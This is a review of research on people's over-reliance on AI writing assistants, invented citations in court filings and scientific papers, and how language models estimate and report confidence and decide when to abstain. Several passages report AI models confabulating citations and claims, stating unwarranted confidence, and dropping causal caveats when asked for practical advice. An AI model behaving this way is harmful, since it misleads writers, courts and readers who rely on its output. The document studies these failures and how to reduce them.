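Readers have long used clumsy prose as a rough sign of careless thinking. That sign is much less useful for AI drafts, whose weak passages are usually as fluent as their strong ones. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) asked academic authors to edit abstracts without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts, thought them closer to ready for submission, and rated them more readable, at 73.0 compared with 67.9 for the human-written ones.

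Those authors may have been right to edit less, since a more readable abstract needs less work. To show that polish hides errors, researchers would have to put the same error into a fluent draft and a clumsy one and compare how often people correct it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea as plausible but found no direct test of it among the clinical studies it reviewed. The audio-description experiment comes close to such a test, because people rewrote more of the poorer drafts, but those drafts were worse in content as well as style.

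Length can also hide weak content. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that AI-drafted summaries for drug regulators were so wordy that they obscured critical information and wasted reviewers' time.

### Time and quality in professional writing

People who let some errors through may still produce better work with an assistant than without one. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18% higher. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found similar gains among 758 management consultants using GPT-4, but only on tasks that suited the model. On a business problem the researchers had chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI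 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

Both experiments used models that are now old, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. The difference between tasks still matters, because a single average can hide over-reliance. An assistant may raise the average grade across many tasks while making people do worse on the few where it fails.

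Later trials usually show gains in speed and less consistent gains in quality, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which draws on controlled experiments in professional, legal and academic writing. In one of these, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4 and graded the results without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 finished about 22% faster on average, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

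A follow-up trial also checked the finished work for hallucinations. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students six legal tasks. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that 127 students took part. Some used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves documents and bases its answers on them. Others used o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, and others had no AI. The AI tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks, and the work of students using Vincent AI contained no more hallucinations than that of students without AI.

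Retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Those figures describe the tools' answers, while Schwarcz and colleagues examined the work students handed in, and the students may have used different tools. The students may also have caught some errors, but the result doesn't show how many.

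Time savings depend on which work is counted. The regulatory-writing experiment reports a 97% cut in initial drafting time, but this excludes the time spent finding the buried information and correcting the text. That work can use up much of the saving. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient conversations in which researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

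### What knowledge workers say they do

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Higher confidence in the AI was associated with less self-reported critical thinking, and higher confidence in one's own ability with more. Respondents said they spent less effort producing material and more on checking it and fitting it to their needs. They named time pressure and unfamiliar subjects among the reasons they didn't think more critically.

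These findings are all self-reported. People may not remember how carefully they read an email last week, and Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find the thinking itself hard to observe. The survey also didn't record whether the AI was right, so it can't show over-trust. Someone who has used an assistant for 50 routine emails without a problem may have good reason to read the next one quickly. The researchers add that someone who reuses AI text unchanged may have thought carefully before doing so.

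The survey adds examples from ordinary work, and its results fit the finding that people with more trust in AI followed more of a chatbot's wrong answers. In both cases, it is uncertain which way the cause runs. Confidence may make people check less, but people who never check also rarely find out that the assistant was wrong, so they stay confident.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings give some of the clearest cases of unchecked AI output, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. The total reached 1,398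 by early May 2026 and, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026), 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

These totals imply that the database grew by about five decisions a day both before and after May. That rate was much higher than in 2025 but did not clearly rise during 2026. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

In Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These are about 39% of the American total, so most of the American cases probably involve people representing themselves, who have less training than a lawyer and no colleague to check the citations.

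Invented citations can get past several readers. For a Georgia case from May 2026, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used the hallucinated material, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

The database leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, errors the court never mentioned, and errors the writer caught before filing. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) describes a separate tally of more than 1,000 filings. That tally draws partly on other trackers, so adding it to Charlotin's total would probably count many cases twice.

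### Why a count is not a rate

The number of American decisions involving a lawyer is about 26 times higher for 2026 so far than for 2024. This count alone doesn't show whether an AI-assisted filing has become less likely to contain an invented case. That likelihood is unchanged if lawyers now use AI for 26 times as many filings, but if they use it for 50 times as many, it has fallen because lawyers have become more careful or the tools have improved. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented cases, which would raise the count even if the filings were no different.

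A rate needs a denominator, and the right one depends on the question.

| Question | Divide the invented citations in finished work by |
|---|---|
| How often is a citation in a filing invented? | All citations in all filings |
| How risky is it to draft with AI? | All citations in AI-assisted filings |
| How often do writers let an invented citation through? | All invented citations that assistants gave to writers |

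Only the last of these is a measure of over-reliance, and nobody knows the total needed to turn it into a rate. Courts don't see the drafts that AI assistants wrote for lawyers, so they can't tell how many invented cases the lawyers removed before filing.

Audits of scientific papers can measure the rate of fabricated citations because they start from a known set of papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes an audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and 125.6 million references. The audit found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose roughly tenfold in three years, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

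Estimates of how many papers contain hallucinated references depend on what the auditors count. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the share of papers with at least one had risen by at least 2 percentage points in each of their four collections, including PubMed Central. That is at least one paper in 50, several times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. Zhao and colleagues counted the excess of references that matched no record, while a count of confirmed fabrications will miss cases that are hard to prove. The number confirmed can be much smaller than the number suspected. Denny and colleagues started with 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated after checking them by hand.

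Some widely cited figures are counts rather than rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single conference, EMNLP 2025. This is good evidence that the problem reached prominent venues, but comparing the conferences would require knowing how many papers each one had.

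Zhao and colleagues had access to manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as well as those they accepted, and estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent citations in submissions passed moderation. The moderators don't set out to check references, so this figure is a poor measure of how well they do their job. But researchers could use the same method to estimate how many invented references writers miss. They would need to save the assistant's draft and the text the writer submits, then count the invented references in both.

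### When suggestions change the writer's opinion

Assistants can also influence what writers think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The posts from this group leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a later survey about their own views.

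People may not resist such influence much, because they seldom change text an assistant writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were small. The AI worked from each participant's own rating, notes or text, so many of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate.

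When an assistant's suggestions shift a writer's opinion, the shift is mostly not over-trust, because a writer can absorb an argument without any belief about the assistant's reliability. The question of whether social media is good for society has no right answer, so researchers can't count a shift on it as reliance on wrong output. An uncertainty message would not obviously help, since a one-sided argument can consist entirely of true statements. If a false factual claim in a suggestion changes the writer's mind, however, the writer has relied on wrong output, and a warning about that claim could in principle prevent this.

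### The remedy tested on drafts

Most of this research measured over-trust without testing whether an uncertainty message or abstention reduces it. Biro and colleagues, Do and colleagues and the professional-writing trials gave people drafts but tested neither. The survey and the citation counts couldn't test them, because they were based on observing people's work without changing the assistant.

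In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy, the cognitive forcing function, which is a step that makes people think before they can continue. The 214 participants reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article and tidying council meeting minutes. For each task, they saw the AI's plan and a draft that followed it. In three of the tasks, the researchers put an error in the plan and carried it into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

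One group of participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button. All participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted feedback that accepted faulty output as over-reliance.

Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that answered the what-if question. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but the data support only the conclusion that it did better than the what-if question.

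Their second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, makes even that uncertain. In it, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as in the control group, although the assumptions group was the most accurate in the unadjusted figures. Participants also did better on the tasks with errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the unadjusted figures. These two reversals suggest that accurate feedback may have been coded the wrong way round in one of the analyses.

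The participants also had to use the AI for every task and could comment on its drafts but not edit them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions would have reduced errors in finished work.

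## How a model estimates whether its answer is right

An uncertainty message can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with the wrong ones. The assistant therefore needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Developers can compute this estimate from the probabilities of the words the model generates, or from how closely several of its answers to the same question agree. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or train it to state a more accurate one.

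### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant gives 100 citations, each with 70% confidence, about 70 of them will be correct. To test calibration, researchers group answers with similar stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
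|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 4 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = (0.2 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.04

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The three bands add 4.4, 6.3 and 6.1, for a total of 16.8 over 100 answers and a Brier score of 0.168. Lower is better for both measures.

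Suppose a second model also gets 70 questions right but attaches 70% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a writer decide which answers to check. In the first model's table, the 20 answers with the lowest confidence contain 14 of the 30 errors. When every answer has the same score, checking 20 answers finds 6 errors on average. The second model has no discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the first model's 0.168, because the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

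The usual measure of discrimination alone is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model has an AUROC of 0.5, the level of random guessing. The model in the table has 0.75, and a perfect one would have 1.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports a result close to the constant model. It had models write research-level proofs in theoretical computer science and state their confidence in each. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, compared with 4.3% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a verifier accepted only about 2% of Opus 4.8's proofs, so a confidence near zero on every proof would have given the same low error.

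Developers can fix poor calibration fairly easily if they have a set of graded answers from similar tasks. They replace each confidence score with the share of answers at that score that were correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. This correction can't do much for discrimination, because a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will never score lower afterward.

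*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the same split in a model that makes forecasts. A small classifier that read the model's internal state separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half as large. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time.

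### The probabilities of the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence estimate averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Multiplying the probabilities would give the probability of the whole answer, but that shrinks with every added token, so long answers would always look doubtful. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

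This estimate takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the companies that run commercial models don't always reveal them. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments.

The main weakness is that the probabilities measure doubt about wording as well as doubt about facts. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "France's capital is Paris" 25% of the time. No single answer has a probability above 40%, although every answer names the same city.

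Token probabilities can be badly overconfident in models that reason before they answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the average token probability of such a model's final answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36, which is very poor. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it assigns nearly certain probabilities to the tokens when it writes that answer out. The probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in that test, with an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics problems, however, the AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

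### Agreement among repeated answers

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Its answers will usually agree if it has learned the answer, and often differ if it is making one up. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which isn't. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary.

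Their measure, semantic entropy, compares answers by meaning. The model first answers the question ten times. Another language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. A formula then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The simple version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

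where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model says when a journal first appeared, and seven of its ten answers give 1998, two give 1996 and one gives 2001. The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The result is a score for ranking answers, not a probability of being right, so developers still need marked examples to turn it into a percentage.

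Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for token probabilities. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the researchers withheld the source passages to make errors more common, so the figures are dated. The reason for grouping answers by meaning still applies.

This method takes considerable computation because the assistant must generate ten extra answers for each question, and grouping them can require comparing up to 45 pairs if every answer is different. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to reduce the computation needed. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal state.

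Sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten answers will agree and the entropy will be zero. Entropy will be high if an assistant invents a different article each time it is asked for a citation, but not if it repeats a misattribution that is common on the web. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

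### Asking the model

Of the methods that work with any model, asking for a confidence score along with the answer takes the least computation, because it adds only a few tokens. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions required careful calculation or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word from a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

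Someone who guessed among the four options and always reported 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by reporting 82.7% every time. Its lower score means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Some of that separation may have been easy, because the models tended to report 25% on the unknowable questions, and recognizing that a question is unknowable is simpler than noticing a slip in a calculation.

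Models often state confidence near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small models report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Developers can rescale these scores, but this can't separate answers with the same score.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. Calibration generally improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly worse calibrated on trivia questions and much worse on logic problems.

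A related method shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence estimate. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, the method had an average AUROC of 0.698, about the same as using the token probabilities of the answer itself. It improved with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy may have narrowed since those tests.

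### Training with a penalty for misplaced confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then costs no more than an admission of ignorance, so the training encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues also asked the model for a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

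where correctness is 1 or 0. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term, the penalty, is smallest when the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. The first term is largest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right, so the penalty doesn't train the model to give answers that are sure to be wrong. A reward for calibration alone would, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect score.

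Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on HotpotQA. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six sets of questions unlike the training data, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. That is a large improvement, but the model was still badly calibrated, since its confidence was off by an average of 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

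Most of the extra computation happens during training, but the model also writes more when people use it. It produced an average of 249 tokens per question, including an analysis of its uncertainty, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Leaving out the analysis cut this to 113 tokens and raised the ECE to 0.09, still far below 0.37.

Training of this kind can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, with the same reward. Its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers attribute this to the fact that training adjusts only the confidence values that the model produces.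 Three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, which leaves training few chances to improve how such low values are used. Damani and colleagues did find higher AUROCs after training, so the effect may depend on the starting model.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues show the model examples across the whole confidence scale before this training begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried.

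These rewards need a program that can mark each answer right or wrong, so they suit mathematics and trivia better than most writing tasks.

### Confidence in the claims of a long text

A single confidence score for a whole draft doesn't show which sentences to check. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a report in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented claims about structure. This is only one incident, but it shows why each claim needs its own confidence estimate.

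Token probabilities are hard to use for estimating whether an answer is right, because an improbable word may just be a choice of style. If a draft calls a theory "threadbare" where "weak" was more likely, "threadbare" will have a low probability even if the model is confident in the criticism. A false date in the next sentence may have a higher probability because dates usually appear in that position. Highlighting low-probability words would then draw the writer's attention to the adjective instead of the false date.

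Repeated sampling has a similar problem. If a model writes a biography several times, the second sentence may be about the person's family in one version and career in another, even though the versions differ only in the order of the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then had the original model answer each question three times and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

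In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it takes a lot of computation. For a draft with 20 claims and two questions per claim, the assistant would have to generate 120 extra answers, three per question.

Asking a model to score its confidence in each claim takes less computation. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined 100 claims from biographies. Sources supported 83 of them and contradicted five, and there was too little evidence to judge the other 12. The average stated confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The scores ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.884, but five false claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. Most readers would probably find even 83% reassuring, so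 an assistant that used these scores would need to mark the lowest-ranked claims rather than only show the numbers.

### Whether hedging words match internal confidence

Assistants usually express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such words correspond to a model's internal confidence, even if the model uses them differently from people. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged this share over all sentences with the same hedge.

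The same hedge reflected fairly similar levels of confidence within one dataset but not across datasets. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge differed from the confidence in new sentences with that hedge by 0.11 on the same kind of question and by 0.26 on a different kind. Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence within a dataset, where the standard deviation across hedges was at most 29% of the mean, and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

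Most models' hedges seemed to rank in much the same order from one dataset to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore take a hedge as a rough sign of doubt, but "possibly" may not mean more doubt than "probably".

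Even if a model's wording perfectly matched its internal confidence, it would still state some errors without a hedge. Liu and Cohan measured internal confidence by how consistent a model's sampled answers were, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would count as confident, and stating that mistake without a hedge would count as faithful.

The kind of request also affects how much caution a model expresses. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models descriptions of correlations too weak to show that one thing caused another, such as a link between AI adoption and a company's results. The models warned about this in 91.7% to 100% of their answers when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice. A follow-up prompt to reconsider the causal relationships brought the warning back in at least 71.4%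 of cases.

The follow-up may have worked partly because it named the problem, so the models might not find other weaknesses as easily. But both kinds of prompt contained the same evidence, and the models could evidently describe its limits. A manager who asks for a memo recommending a policy may therefore get fewer warnings than a student who asks about the same data.

### Results for current models

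The best models released since mid-2026 are often well calibrated on short questions. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the median expected calibration error across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. A specialized model that returns a probability for each label did worse, with a median of 0.157.

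*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points, while the leading models in July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But its confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so its confidence would do little to help a user spot a particular mistake.

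Two other tests compare average confidence with accuracy. Sánchez had models read values from charts, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) had them name the author of a text.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
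| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

Fable 5.2's confidence scores also separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. When it gave a confidence of 25% or more, which it did for a quarter of the texts, it was right 86.6% of the time. The overall figures imply that it was right on only about 7% of the rest. A user could therefore use the scores to judge which answers were more likely to be right, without taking the percentages literally. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the wrong author with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2.

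Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores on ConfidenceBench, but both were poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scale AI publishes the exam results and calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, in February 2026 Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly and had an error of 50%.

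Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this. The same article cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggesting that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found the same problem on a smaller scale in trivia questions, where "Hazell" was marked wrong because the key listed "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four points and made them look substantially better calibrated.

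## When to answer and when to decline

After an assistant estimates how likely its answer is to be right, it still has to decide whether to answer. That decision depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the good a right one would do.

### The threshold

Give a right answer the value 1, a wrong answer the value −*c* and a declined answer the value 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

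*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is more than 0 only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

Suppose a false citation would harm a writer three times as much as a genuine one would help. Then *c*, the ratio of harm to benefit, is 3, and the assistant should give the citation only if it is more than 75% likely to be genuine. This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9. If wrong answers do no harm, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit the idea partly to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition errors.

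In practice, the assistant seldom knows *c*. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for usually does less damage than a wrong weight limit for an elevator, to use two examples from Kalai and colleagues. The damage also depends on the user. A false reference takes up a few minutes of a writer's time if they look up every reference, but may do much more harm if they paste it into a court filing. Over-trust therefore raises *c*, and an assistant whose users rarely check its work should decline more often.

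Valuing a declined answer at 0 is a simplification too. If it has a value of −*d* instead, perhaps because the user must search for the article themselves, the threshold for answering falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 3 and *d* at 0.2, the threshold is 70%.

The rule also works only if *p* is calibrated. The forecasting model described earlier was right only 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. With *c* at 3, the model would give those forecasts when it should decline.

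### Errors and coverage

Suppose a model would get 800 of 1,000 questions right. Its developers make it decline the 150 questions on which it is least confident, of which it would have got 100 wrong and 50 right. Users lose those 50 right answers, and the model now gives 750 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Its coverage is 85%, and its selective error rate, the share of wrong answers among those it gives, has fallen from 20% to 11.8%.

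The developers could raise the threshold further. The next 150 questions in the table contain 50 errors, and the 150 after that contain 15. The last two columns give the total value of the answers under the rule above.

| Declined | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective error rate | Right answers lost | Value if *c* = 1 | Value if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 20% | 0 | 600 | 200 |
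| 150 | 85% | 100 | 11.8% | 50 | 650 | 450 |
| 300 | 70% | 50 | 7.1% | 150 | 600 | 500 |
| 450 | 55% | 35 | 6.4% | 285 | 480 | 410 |

Each row is a point on the curve of selective error rate against coverage. Declining becomes less efficient as coverage falls. The first 150 declined questions remove two wrong answers for each right one lost, while the last 150 remove one wrong answer for every nine right ones lost. The best of these points is 85% coverage if *c* is 1 and 70% if *c* is 3. This agrees with the threshold rule, because the model would get two-thirds of the second 150 questions right, which is above the 50% threshold for *c* = 1 and below the 75% threshold for *c* = 3.

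Changing the threshold moves the assistant along this curve, so fewer errors always mean less coverage. For a given set of answers, only a better confidence signal can improve both. If a better signal led the assistant to decline 120 questions, 110 of which it would have answered wrongly, coverage would be 88% and the selective error rate 10.2%, both better than in the second row. A signal that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would leave the error rate at about 20% however many questions the assistant declined. A perfect signal would remove all 200 errors at 80% coverage.

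Correcting a model's calibration usually doesn't change the curve, but it helps developers choose the right point on it. A more accurate model has a better curve because it has fewer errors to remove.

A low selective error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors in the finished work, because users may still need answers to the declined questions. If users guessed on all 150 and got half of them wrong, the total would be 175 errors, compared with 200 if the model had answered everything and users had accepted every answer. Declining can also affect whether users accept the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that declining made users who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the assistant's other advice, while other users tended to become less willing.

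### Declining part of a text

The threshold rule works badly if an assistant applies it to a whole draft. The 20-claim draft in the earlier example had a 54% chance of containing no errors. With *c* at 3, an assistant that treated the draft as a single answer would refuse to write it, although nearly every sentence was sound. Partial abstention applies the rule to each claim, so the assistant can keep the good claims and drop the doubtful ones or make them less specific.

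In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast the specific answer "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn", and suggest that a model should give the most useful answer that still meets its confidence threshold. Suppose an assistant is 45% sure that a journal first appeared on 12 March 1998, 70% sure that it was in March 1998 and 95% sure that it was in 1998. If its threshold is 75%, it should write "1998".

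Giving a less specific answer works better for dates and quantities than for citations. An assistant that doubts a reference can replace it with "research suggests", which is more likely to be true. But a person writing with the assistant's help can't look up "research", and nothing in the sentence shows that the assistant failed to find a reliable source. Omitting the claim also hides the doubt, unless the assistant marks the gap.

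Dropping claims can also change the meaning of those that remain. If an assistant is sure that a medicine is safe for adults but unsure about an exception for pregnant women, deleting the exception makes the answer more dangerous. The assistant has to score its confidence in each claim and also check which claims qualify others.

### Statistical guarantees

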